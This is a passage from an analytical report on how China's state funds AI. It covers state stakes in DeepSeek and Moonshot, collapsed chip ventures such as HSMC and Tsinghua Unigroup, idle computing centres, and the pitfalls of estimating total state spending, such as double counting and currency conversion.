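The state has almost no voting power in DeepSeek. China Mobile and the other second-round investors have no votes, and the AI fund's stake is tiny. State-owned institutions accepted these terms, which suggests they wanted a share of a popular company more than a say in running it. CITIC Securities had another commercial reason to invest. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired it to prepare a stock-market listing in Shanghai.

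But the size of a stake is a poor guide to control. A company that Liang controls owned 83% of the same partnership before the second round and 0.0001% afterwards. That company still manages the partnership, so Liang keeps control of a block worth more than 100 billion yuan with almost no money in it. This control depends on the contract, and a state investor could also have control by contract.

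The state made such an arrangement with ByteDance in 2021, when a firm partly owned by the China Internet Investment Fund, the internet regulator's fund, bought 1% of the company's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. Regulators care a great deal about what ByteDance's apps show people, and a director can follow that from inside the company. A similar seat at DeepSeek would be more informative than another billion yuan of state investment, especially if it came with a veto over research plans or model releases. None of the reports on either round mentions such a seat.

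The AI fund's direct stake is still odd, because it could have joined Liang's partnership like everyone else if it had only wanted a financial return. State funds may have rules that favour holding shares directly, or the fund may have wanted a shareholder's right to inspect the accounts. Beijing may also have wanted an initial stake that it could enlarge later. Such a stake costs little, and any of the three hypotheses can easily explain it.

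Beijing also has plenty of influence over DeepSeek that doesn't depend on shares. The company needs approval from regulators to list in Shanghai, permission to offer its models to the public, and access to scarce chips. State investors' stakes therefore add little to what the government could already make DeepSeek do.

### Moonshot and the other laboratories

State investors have played a larger role at Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. The AI fund reportedly led a $3.5 billion round, which would have bought about 10% of the company at its $35 billion valuation. If the fund supplied a third of the money, it owns roughly 3% of Moonshot, more than ten times its percentage of DeepSeek.

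WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to government bodies, nearly four times the state's apparent share of DeepSeek. Some of the gap probably exists because WireScreen counted indirect holdings, while the DeepSeek figure seems to count only investors that are themselves state-owned. The rest may be because Liang could put 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek and choose among eager investors, while most start-ups have to take large sums from whoever offers them.

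The state holds a larger share of Moonshot than of DeepSeek, perhaps because state investors bought what was for sale. They could buy into Moonshot earlier, and they invested far more in DeepSeek as soon as Liang let them. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a centrally directed effort favoured Moonshot because officials judged it more likely to succeed.

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so they can raise money from investors around the world. In September 2026 Zhipu began selling $5 billion of shares and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The report doesn't give the amount bought by state investors. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the state's share of the leading labs' total financing. DeepSeek and Moonshot may not be typical of these labs.

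### Steering without paying

These accounts fit an assisted race well, and their simplest reading is that the state isn't running China's frontier AI effort. Companies provide most of the money and expect to earn it back, and their founders keep control. Liang's commitment to AGI came before any outside investment, let alone the state's.

Heavy private spending may also mean that the state doesn't need to pay. If companies are already spending hundreds of billions of yuan on something Beijing wants, a subsidy would be a waste, and officials can use licences, access to chips and informal requests to steer companies toward what it wants. On this reading, private funding is weak evidence about Beijing's goals but stronger evidence against a crash program, which the state would have to pay for.

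ByteDance's spending offers some evidence of this kind of steering. According to Feng, the company is giving Chinese AI chips a larger share of its budget, partly to heed Beijing's call and partly to reduce its geopolitical risk. This changes how an enormous private budget is spent, at little cost to the state, but it probably doesn't speed up AGI. Lau says Chinese chips are good enough to run Tencent's models, but that restrictions on advanced chips will affect training and may delay its next model. A government racing to AGI would want its laboratories to train on the best chips available. Pushing them towards domestic chips makes more sense as support for the chip industry, though it could also be preparation for a long race in which foreign chips are unavailable.

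Analysts can't tell from most company decisions whether the state ordered them, because the state and the company want the same thing. They learn more when the two interests conflict. For example, Tencent might hand a large block of chips to DeepSeek while its own products were short of computing, or ByteDance might shut a profitable service to free chips for a training run. Neither decision would make commercial sense without compensation. Several such decisions in the same month would be strong evidence that someone above the companies had ordered them.

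Alibaba may soon provide a test of whether Beijing is steering companies towards AGI. In November 2026 Wu said that changes in countries' rules on computing would affect Alibaba's plans, and that it might lower its long-term computing targets and total investment. If Beijing is steering companies towards AGI, it should try to prevent or offset a large cut at one of the country's leading developers, perhaps by offering cheap loans, directing chips to Alibaba, or having China Mobile build the missing data centres. If Alibaba cuts back and nobody makes up the difference, the steering hypothesis will look weaker. The test isn't perfect, because Beijing might help Alibaba only to protect a large cloud company, or fail to help because it has no chips to give.

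DeepSeek's planned listing could settle some questions about its funding. A company that lists in Shanghai has to publish a prospectus that discloses its main shareholders, the government grants it has received, and its largest customers and suppliers. Large grants or a state veto would support the view that the state is steering DeepSeek. If one state-owned operator supplied most of DeepSeek's computing below the market price, that would be stronger evidence, because the subsidy wouldn't appear in either funding round.

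## Failed projects and wasted money

An analyst who knows how much a state has spent on AI still has to ask how much AI it got for the money. Some of the money never reaches a working factory or computer, and some of the computers do little useful work. China has lost money in at least six ways:

- Fraudsters take public money for projects they don't expect to work.
- Officials back founders who know nothing about the technology.
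- Many cities build the same thing for the same few customers.
- Buyers choose chips that are too old or that don't run their customers' software.
- Developers build where land and power are cheap but users are far away.
- Export controls and limited factory capacity keep the best chips out of reach, whatever the buyer's budget.

Better management could prevent much of this waste, but it can't produce advanced chips that nobody is allowed to sell to China.

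### Wuhan Hongxin

In 2017 a new company, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), set out to make chips at 7 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Caixin (2021) reported that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, had reached only 14 nanometres by 2021. HSMC planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) in two stages, nearly as much as the first phase of the Big Fund.

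SVMI's *How China's would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* reports that HSMC's largest shareholder, Beijing Guangliang Blueprint Technology, was two weeks old when it established the company. According to ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, the founders had no background in semiconductors and some had no college degree. They still hired Chiang Shang-Yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, who later called the experience a nightmare.

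KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* explains how the scheme brought in cash. Its organiser, Bao, gave the construction contract to Wuhan Torch, which had never built a chip factory, and obtained old SMIC factory drawings to speed up the planning. Torch helped finance its client by paying HSMC a deposit of hundreds of millions of yuan to win the job. Bao needed only walls and a roof, because a visible building helped to attract more government money.

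HSMC owned some real equipment, including an imported machine that could help produce 7-nanometre chips. Wuhan's government touted the machine, but Caixin found that it was not unique in China. An industry source said SMIC had around ten like it.

In July 2020 the district government reported that HSMC had a large funding gap and might stall. In February 2021 the company asked all 240 employees to resign and said it had no plans to restart, according to Choi's *"Everyone Resign" China's Semiconductor Ambition Worth 20 Trillion Won Crushed*.

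A co-founder of Blueprint had meanwhile started a second chip company, in Jinan, that attracted 59.8 billion yuan of government investment and subsidies, according to SVMI. In 2019, an analyst adding up announced chip projects could have counted 188 billion yuan for these two companies alone. HSMC probably lost far less than the 128 billion yuan it had planned to spend, because it ran out of money long before spending that much. The headline figure therefore overstates both the money wasted and the resulting capability.

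### Tsinghua Unigroup

Tsinghua Unigroup bought real chip companies, but it couldn't repay the money it borrowed to do so. *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025) describes how Zhao gained control of the company, an offshoot of Tsinghua University, in 2010. Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019. It paid 16.2 billion yuan for two phone-chip designers, Spreadtrum and RDA, and $2.5 billion for 51% of H3C, which makes network equipment.

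Zhao paid for long-term investments with short-term debt, so Unigroup had to keep borrowing to repay earlier loans. In 2018 the university began to withdraw, and lenders could no longer assume it would support the company. Unigroup could not sell new bonds from March 2019, defaulted in November 2020 and entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021. Two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, took it over in 2022.

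In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to life imprisonment. The court found that an associate's companies had gained more than 470 million yuan by cheaply buying property that Unigroup should have bought. It also found that Zhao had cost the state another 890 million yuan by handing profitable business to associates and overpaying them for services. A smaller offence brings the total to about 1.4 billion yuan.

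That is only half a percent of Unigroup's peak assets, so debt explains much more of the collapse than corruption does. The crimes also had little to do with chipmaking. According to Caixin, they mainly concerned a science park in Beijing and the construction of a campus for the memory-chip maker YMTC.

Much of what Unigroup bought survived its default. Spreadtrum and RDA merged into Unisoc, which became the largest independent phone-chip company in mainland China. Xiao writes in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* that Unigroup itself is on a less ambitious path. An analyst who counted the whole 297.8 billion yuan as wasted would be badly wrong, because a bankruptcy can wipe out a company's owners but leave its engineers and products in place.

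### Corruption at the Big Fund

Zhao came under investigation in 2022 during a wider crackdown on the chip industry that centred on the Big Fund, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). That July the Communist Party's disciplinary body confirmed it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president. Investigators also detained a partner at one of the fund's sub-funds and Lu Jun, a former executive at Sino IC Capital, which managed the fund's assets. The South China Morning Post compared the affair to the Hanxin scandal of 2006, when a celebrated Chinese computer chip turned out to be fake.

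TechNode (2023) reported that investigators went on to investigate six more senior figures after Ding, and that Zhang Xin, a former industry ministry official, took over the fund in March 2023. The party expelled Lu for bribery. No court verdict against Ding or Lu appears to be public, so outsiders don't know how much money was involved or which investments it affected.

A fund can make money even when its managers take bribes. The South China Morning Post reported that the Big Fund's first phase was very profitable and that more than two thirds of its money went to chip factories such as SMIC's. But a manager who takes bribes may still choose a supplier who pays them over one with a better machine, and a rising stock market can hide the effect of that choice for years.

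Two years after the investigations began, the Chinese government opened the fund's third and largest phase, so it evidently still considered chips worth funding despite the scandal.

### The origins of the idle-centre figures

The most widely repeated evidence of waste in AI itself concerns computing centres. Warnings go back to at least October 2024, when *Tech war* (Pan, 2024) reported that China had built or started building more than 250 data centres and risked a glut.

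In a July 2025 Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), four unnamed sources put the centres' utilisation at around 20 to 30%. Reuters also reviewed government procurement documents and found over 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Wang gives the same figures in a later essay, but probably took them from this report, so the essay shouldn't count as independent evidence.

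The cancellations are weak evidence of waste. A city that drops a project before construction starts loses little more than its planning costs, and dropping a bad project is good management. Idle centres are much more expensive. Huxiu describes one in western China, designed for about a thousand chips, that costs over 30 million yuan a year to run. Less than half of its racks hold servers, and those servers are less than 30% used, so the centre runs at under 15% of its full capacity.

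Newer estimates of utilisation look much like the one from 2025, but they measure different things:

| Estimate | Origin | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–30% | Four unnamed Reuters sources, 2025 | Utilisation, not defined further |
| About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute | Average use of AI computing centres |
| Under 30% | Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, 2026 | Useful output as a share of nominal capacity |
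| 36.8% | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for 2025 | Chip-hours used as a share of chip-hours available |
| 20% | Unnamed data in a JPMorgan report | Data centres of all kinds that aren't idle |

Zhang Jin's figure of 30% is the easiest to misread. He multiplies the chips' average speed, as a share of what they should reach (60%), by how fully they are loaded (50%). By his estimate the chips are idle about half the time, not 70% of it, and a centre that was constantly busy would still score only 60%. 凤凰网 distinguishes five meanings of "utilisation", from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing that earns money. It also criticises the JPMorgan figure for mixing AI centres with ordinary data centres.

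The academy's estimate is the most precise, but it can't cover the whole country. It is about 3.8 billion available chip-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. A chip available all year provides 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours equal only about 434,000 chips. If ChinaTalk's Skeptic is right, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone. The estimate probably leaves out most of the clusters that internet companies run for themselves, which matter most for frontier models.

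### Shortage and surplus in 2026

By spring 2026 China's AI companies were short of computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that model developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices. Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to free up computing power for its models. Rents for Nvidia's H100 chips in China rose by 20 to 30% from October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

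Estimates of GPU utilisation barely changed despite the shortage. In May a power-grid researcher quoted in Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026) still put it below 30%. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes an executive at a Shanghai network company as saying in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time.

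Idle centres can coexist with unmet demand because customers want computing that those centres can't supply. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand. Reuters found that many western centres had missed a 20-millisecond target for the delay in reaching users, and that their mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips made them hard to link. Huxiu adds that officials had judged the centres by investment, number of racks and nominal computing power, which don't depend on whether a centre has customers.

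Averaging utilisation across centres can also greatly understate how many chips are in use. Suppose a country has 90 small centres with 1,000 chips each, running at 20% utilisation, and ten large ones with 50,000 chips each, running at 90%. Average utilisation is 27% across centres but 79% across chips. China's real numbers are unknown, but Huxiu reports a similar pattern, with utilisation of 90 to 95% at the leading platforms and 20 to 30% at many small centres.

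*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) rejects the common view that China's data centres are empty. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities, building by building, and puts China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. The largest tenant leases a fifth of China's capacity. This is good evidence against a nationwide glut of buildings, but it doesn't refute the low estimates of use at local AI centres, because a tenant can lease a building and leave many of its chips underused.

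The shortage therefore doesn't disprove the 30% figure, but it makes the figure less useful for judging the leading laboratories, which are short of computing even if some county data centres are half empty.

### What money can't buy

Huxiu describes a new hall in a western computing park, meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, with less than 20% of its racks filled. A directed AGI program would need sites this large, but whoever paid for this one evidently couldn't fill it, either because the chips weren't available or because customers didn't want them.

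Chinese factories can't yet make up for the missing foreign chips. SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, Huxiu estimates, while demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) describes restricted access to the best GPUs as the most serious cost burden on Chinese data centres. If Beijing doubled its computing subsidies next year, much of the extra money would probably go to higher rents for the same chips.

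Chinese companies can get around part of the problem by investing abroad. Investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion. About a third of it is Chinese, and ByteDance accounts for more than $2.1 billion. That spending gives a laboratory more computing power but doesn't fill any of the centres that Chinese cities have paid for.

Beijing has responded to the waste by tightening approvals. The planning commission reviewed the whole sector in 2025, increased its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It wanted evidence that proposed centres had customers and would reach a minimum level of use. It also set a target of having at least 60% of the country's data centres in use by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. The industry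 ministry is working with the state telecoms companies on a network to sell spare computing power, and hopes to standardise the network nationwide by 2028. Huxiu reports that about 70% of China's AI computing was connected to a national network by mid-2026. However, connecting old chips doesn't make them suitable for frontier training.

### Subsidies and productivity

Economists have found that Chinese subsidies often do little for productivity. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines subsidies to China's listed companies between 2007 and 2018. The money tended to go to less productive firms, and firms that received more of it had slower productivity growth afterwards. Subsidies for research and innovation did no better than the rest. Subsidies were, however, associated with higher employment, which officials also want.

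These are correlations, and officials may have been helping companies that were already in trouble. Productivity is also a narrow test, because a government may accept an inefficient chip factory in return for a chip supply that nobody can cut off.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) found in *China's Industrial Policy* that support for shipbuilding greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but cost much more than the industry gained. Subsidies that drew in new shipyards were especially wasteful, which is a bad sign for local AI funds, since these often exist to attract new companies. The finding also fits Beraja and colleagues' study of AI firms, in which state-backed firms grew quickly but started out weak.

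### Electric cars, chips and frontier models

Wang replies to the critics that China has built strong industries this way before. Around 500 electric-vehicle companies started between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies and tax breaks. When the subsidies began to shrink, about 400 closed. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply, and in 2025 the largest, BYD, sold 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees the same waste and rapid growth in solar power and now in AI, where fierce competition has cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%.

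Chipmaking also supports Wang's argument, because judging the whole effort by HSMC would miss its successes. The system that produced HSMC also financed the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, as well as SMIC, which went from 14-nanometre chips in 2021 to making AI chips by the million. Fortune reported in 2024 that the earlier failures and scandals had come alongside high-profile successes, which may have encouraged Beijing to invest more.

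The comparison with the car industry applies best to AI products such as robots and driverless taxis, where many companies can try different designs and compete for customers. It applies less well to frontier models, mainly because they need scale. A small carmaker can sell a few thousand good cars, learn from them and grow, but a hundred centres with a thousand chips each can't easily train the model that one centre with 100,000 chips could. Spreading money thinly therefore does more damage in frontier AI than in carmaking.

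Access to chips is another difference between AI and electric cars. China could make most of what an electric car needs and could usually buy the rest. A Chinese AI laboratory can't freely buy the best Nvidia chips, and it may have to wait years for SMIC to catch up. That wait is tolerable if the government wants a strong AI industry by 2035, but very harmful if it thinks the first country to reach AGI will win.

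Private money paid for most of China's large language models. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. At least 130 models had appeared by mid-2023, which Baidu's chief executive called a significant waste of computing power, and a few of the companies behind them now make models close to the world's best. Their success strongly suggests that China can produce frontier AI, but it is poor evidence that state funds are an efficient way to do it.

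Sixth Tone makes a gentler version of the reply, comparing idle data centres to the "dark fibre" that American companies laid in the 1990s. Most of it lay unused after the dot-com crash but later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. Buildings and power connections could well be reused in the same way. AI chips are less promising, since Huxiu suggests they may lose their value in under two years. Many local centres also stood largely idle even as Chinese use of AI models grew about 1,400-fold between early 2024 and March 2026, which casts doubt on the idea that rising demand will fill them.

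### Waste as evidence of priority

Waste weakens spending as evidence of a state's capability more than as evidence of its priorities. If a state spends 100 billion yuan on computing centres and gets only 30 billion yuan's worth of useful computing, an analyst should use the smaller figure to estimate its capability. An estimate of how much the state cares about computing should stay closer to the larger figure, because the state gave up the full 100 billion.

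It weakens the second inference somewhat, since some local officials build centres mainly to raise their investment figures. HSMC's backers in Wuhan clearly wanted an advanced chip factory, but they failed to check who was building it, which suggests that they also wanted to be able to announce one.

Crash programs also waste money, so the type of waste is more informative than the amount. A government in a hurry might pay too much for chips, finance several rival designs at once or build a huge cluster before the software is ready. China's idle data centres mostly reflect scattered building and weak demand, which fits industrial policy better than a crash program. Beijing's response also fits industrial policy. The planning commission has set utilisation targets and asked for proof of customers, whereas a government racing to AGI would have good reason to move usable chips from half-empty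 centres to its best laboratory.

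## Estimates of total state spending on AI

China publishes no total for state spending on AI, so analysts have to estimate it. They can start with a broad category, such as the science budget, and estimate AI's share of it, or they can add up the funds, loans and projects they can find.

Top-down estimates are weakest in the share of spending they assign to AI, which is often little more than a guess. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) gives an example. The education ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which supervise nearly half of China's state key laboratories, had budgeted 2.4 billion yuan for research there. If every laboratory got the same amount, about 29% of this, or 700 million yuan, would go to information and communications technology. As an estimate of AI spending, this could be too low, because a large AI laboratory may get far more than an average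 one, or too high, because some of the money must pay for other work, such as research on phone networks.

Bottom-up estimates tend to miss some spending because analysts don't find every project. They can also be far too high if the analyst counts money twice or counts loans and guarantees at face value. In March 2026, Xinhua reported that 26 banks had signed contracts worth more than 390 billion yuan with technology companies under a special guarantee plan. A guarantee costs money only when a borrower fails to repay. If 2% of the loans went bad, the cost would be about 8 billion yuan.

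Adding unlike things produces the biggest errors. China Banking News lists several sources of technology finance for 2025, and an analyst in a hurry could add them up:

| Item | Billion yuan | Why it doesn't belong in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI investment by large companies | 490 | Mostly private money |
| National science budget | 1,240 | Mostly not for AI |
| Loans to small technology firms | 3,270 | A stock built up over years, which borrowers must repay |
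| National venture capital fund | 1,000 | Mostly money that the state hopes others will supply |
| Sum | 6,000 | |

China Banking News keeps these items separate. The 6 trillion yuan would be more than 4% of China's GDP, and hardly any of it is state spending on AI in 2025.

### Counting the same money twice

The Big Fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan and the National AI fund has 60.06 billion, which seems to make 404 billion. But 60 billion of the AI fund's money came from the Big Fund, so the correct total is:

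344 + 60.06 − 60 = 344.06 billion yuan

The simple sum is about 17% too high. Adding the 71 billion yuan in Guotou Jixin, the equipment fund that the third phase also finances, would raise the overestimate to 38%.

The same money can appear in several announcements as it moves from banks to funds to companies. When the AI fund put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek, that money was part of the Big Fund's capital, the AI fund's capital and DeepSeek's 51-billion-yuan funding round. One of the state banks behind the Big Fund may also have included some of it in the total it reported as support for technology. An analyst who added up every announcement could count some of the money four times.

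To avoid double counting, analysts can count money at only one point in the funding chain. Counting what governments and state banks pay in shows how much the state has committed. Counting what companies receive gives more information about AI spending, but the records are worse and some overlap remains. Recorded Future warns that data on private investment in Chinese AI companies probably include some government money, so adding them to guidance-fund investments would count that money twice.

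### How 100 billion yuan becomes a trillion

Zhu reports that the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is meant to turn 100 billion yuan of central money into one trillion through its regional funds and their sub-funds. Wang puts the registered capital of the three regional funds at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each. Lin and Tang (2026) note in *Government Investment Funds* that a parent fund can usually supply no more than 20 to 30% of a sub-fund's capital.

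Those figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose the regional funds have 125 billion yuan between them, 100 billion of it from the centre. They supply a quarter of the capital of their sub-funds, which then pay for half of each funding round they join:

| Stage | Total, billion yuan | Central money's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National fund | 100 | 100% |
| Regional funds | 125 | 80% |
| Sub-funds | 500 | 20% |
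| Companies' funding rounds | 1,000 | 10% |

Each row contains the one above it, so adding the rows would also double-count money. Officials may be counting the trillion at the sub-fund stage, which would require more outside money than this example assumes. The right figure for state spending is the central government's 100 billion, or about 10 billion a year over the fund's ten-year investment period, plus whatever regional governments and state-owned companies contribute.

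A tenfold increase looks ambitious. *政府引导基金的抉与择*, a brokerage report by 魏, 陈 and colleagues (2024), estimates that two layers of funds multiply public money about four times. At that rate, the central government's 100 billion would become 400 billion.

Officials can get higher multiples by counting more generously. Huanqiu reports that a 35.7 billion yuan national fund for small companies had helped the companies it backed raise more than 480 billion yuan in new equity, over 13 times the fund's size. But good companies would have raised some of this money anyway, and some of it probably came from other state funds.

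### How much the guidance funds hold

Guidance funds are the largest item in many estimates, and their reported size varies by trillions of yuan. The two most useful counts are CSET's for 2022 and Wang's for the end of 2024. Both rely on Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm.

| Date | Number of funds | Target, trillion yuan | Money behind them, trillion yuan | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
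| 2022 | 2,107 | 12.84 | 6.51 raised | Guidance funds, coverage of infrastructure unclear |
| End of 2024 | 2,178 | Not given | 7.7 committed | All guidance funds |
| End of 2024 | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 committed | Without public-private infrastructure funds |

The 12.84 trillion figure for 2022 is a target and the 7.7 trillion figure for 2024 is committed capital, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the funds shrank by 40%. Comparing 6.51 trillion for 2022 with 7.7 trillion for 2024 is fairer and suggests growth of 18%. But if the 2022 count left out infrastructure funds, the 2024 figure to use is 6.44 trillion, and the total barely changed.

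The infrastructure funds account for the whole gap between the two 2024 figures. They number only 155 but average about 8 billion yuan each, compared with about 3 billion for the others. Since they mostly finance public works, the 6.44 trillion yuan figure, which excludes them, is the better starting point for estimating AI spending. But that figure is the total promised to every favoured industry over two decades.

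Other counts differ more. Lin and Tang put commitments at over 8 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, but they also reproduce another data firm's chart that appears to show 3.35 trillion in 1,627 funds on the same date. He Jie, the political adviser quoted by 杨, spoke of about 4.5 trillion yuan "under management" in mid-2024, which may be closer to what backers have paid in. Reported targets also vary. For 2023, 杨 cites 12.19 trillion yuan and Caixin Global (2025) more than 13 trillion.

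Estimates from different sources differ by more than spending could plausibly change in a year, so analysts should avoid measuring growth by comparing one source's figure for one year with another source's figure for the next.

### Rival estimates of AI spending

In the best-known recent estimate, Bank of America expected capital expenditure on AI in China to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, up to 48% more than in 2024, with the government supplying as much as 400 billion yuan, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. Tech Wire Asia gives the government's share as $56 billion. Both articles describe the same forecast, so they aren't independent estimates.

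The government's 400 billion yuan would be about a third of the national science budget for that year. Most of it must therefore come from elsewhere, such as special-purpose bonds, state funds or state-owned companies. Bank of America's forecast is also hard to reconcile with Renmin University's, in which large companies alone invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Adding the government's 400 billion gives 890 billion, well above Bank of America's total. Renmin's researchers count the state-owned telecoms operators as companies. If Bank of America counts them as part of the government, that may explain much of the gap.

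Recorded Future estimated, with low confidence, that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. For guidance funds, it spread the $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced to AI firms evenly over 2013–2023, which gives $16.7 billion a year. That figure is probably too high, because the $184 billion includes investments from as early as 2000 and rests on a very broad definition of an AI firm.

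Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) covers company investment, not government spending. Quoting its $70 billion as "China's AI spending" next to the other figures would therefore compare company money with public money.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | Covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET, 2019 | A few billion dollars | 2018 | Government AI research, civilian and military |
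| Recorded Future, research | Several billion dollars a year | Recent years, to early 2025 | Central government AI research |
| Recorded Future, funds | $16.7 billion a year | 2013–2023 | Guidance-fund investment in AI firms |
| Bank of America | Up to $56 billion | 2025 | Government part of AI capital expenditure |
| Goldman Sachs | $70 billion | Forecast from November 2025 | Companies' data centres |

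These figures conflict much less than they seem to. Central research spending and guidance-fund investment hardly overlap, so adding them gives roughly $20 to 23 billion a year, or about 140 to 165 billion yuan. This total excludes computing centres financed by bonds, purchases by state-owned companies and most military spending. Bank of America's figure probably includes some of these.

A reasonable range for state money going into AI in 2025 is therefore about 140 to 400 billion yuan. This is between 0.1 and 0.3% of that year's GDP, which China's National Bureau of Statistics put at 140.2 trillion yuan. The true figure could lie outside the range because the low end relies on an average from years when China's AI industry was smaller, and the high end is the top of a bank's forecast and covers only capital expenditure.

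These estimates have also quickly become outdated. At their recent pace, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would spend about $145 billion in 2026, twice Goldman Sachs' figure for the whole group of AI providers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable new estimate for the government. If its spending had stayed at 400 billion yuan, its share of the total would have fallen from more than half in 2025 to less than a third.

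### The cost of industrial policy as a whole

Economists have put more work into estimating what China spends to support all its industries. In *Red Ink*, DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) estimated that it spent 1.71 trillion yuan in 2019, or 1.73% of GDP, which they consider a minimum. They tried to count only the subsidy in each transaction, such as the interest saved on a loan or any premium the state pays for shares.

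Guidance funds had raised 5.65 trillion yuan by the end of 2020, but DiPippo and colleagues estimated their subsidy for 2018 at 70 billion yuan, about an eightieth of that total. They took the average amount raised per year over three years and assumed that the funds overpaid for their shares by 10%. They applied the same 10% to every country in the study, and doubling it would double the subsidy.

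The estimate of direct subsidies is based on the accounts of listed companies. It was scaled up to cover all state-owned firms but not all private ones, because the government doesn't publish private firms' total sales. It therefore omits subsidies to unlisted private companies, including many AI start-ups. The largest item in the total was cheap credit, at 509 billion yuan. State-owned companies paid about 1.4 percentage points less than private firms on bonds and half a point less on bank loans.

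*Red Ink* also avoids counting tax relief twice. Large companies receive 46% of China's tax relief for research, and listed ones may report it again among their general tax refunds. DiPippo and colleagues therefore subtracted the large companies' share of the relief from the refunds.

Small changes in assumptions have large effects on these estimates. Kennedy later revised the calculation, and The Wire China reported a new figure of about 4.9% of GDP, or $700 billion a year, nearly three times the original. *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to estimate that industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates that the policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2% by misallocating resources.

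Land probably explains part of the gap between the IMF's figure and the one in *Red Ink*, which puts cheap land at only 0.21% of GDP. DiPippo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be far too low, because an earlier IMF study found more than 1% for 2010–2015.

Applied to China's 2025 GDP, the three estimates give 2.4, 5.6 and 6.9 trillion yuan. Assuming that AI receives 5 to 10% of this support would give AI between 120 and 690 billion yuan, but that percentage would be a guess. The totals are more useful for ruling out claims that are too high. For example, a claim that China gives AI 3 trillion yuan a year in subsidies would exceed the low estimate for all industries combined.

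They also shouldn't be compared directly with Bank of America's 400 billion yuan. If the state buys a server at the market price and rents it out at the market price, the whole purchase counts as capital expenditure but none of it is a subsidy.

### Yuan, dollars and purchasing power

*Red Ink* converts 1.71 trillion yuan to both $248 billion and $407 billion. The smaller figure uses the 2019 market exchange rate, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. The larger one uses purchasing power parity, the rate at which a typical collection of goods and services would cost the same in both countries. That rate is lower, about 4.2 yuan to the dollar, because many things are cheaper in China.

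Neither rate suits a whole AI budget. A Chinese laboratory pays world prices for imported chips, so that part needs the market rate. Local salaries and construction are cheaper than in America, so purchasing power is a better guide there. Suppose a laboratory spent 10 billion yuan in 2019, 7 billion on imported chips and 3 billion on local staff and buildings:

7 ÷ 6.9 + 3 ÷ 4.2 ≈ $1.7 billion

Converting all spending at the market exchange rate would give $1.4 billion, and converting it all at purchasing power parity would give $2.4 billion. The more a project depends on imported chips, the more the purchasing power conversion overstates its spending.

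Even the mixed method has problems. Export controls can make a foreign chip more expensive in China than elsewhere, so converting its price at the market rate overstates what the laboratory gets. Top AI researchers can work abroad, so their pay may be closer to American levels than builders' pay is. Chinese-made chips are even harder to convert because they are priced in yuan and have no exact American equivalent. Analysts comparing capability would do better to measure computing power instead of spending.

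A government's AI spending as a share of its budget or GDP is a better measure of how much it prioritizes AI than a total converted into another currency, because the share is the same in any currency.

### Lessons from defence spending

Intelligence agencies had to estimate spending from opaque accounts long before AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union published a single figure for defence spending, which few outsiders believed. The CIA instead counted Soviet troops and weapons and estimated their cost in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of defence spending as a share of Soviet output, from 6–8% to 11–13%.

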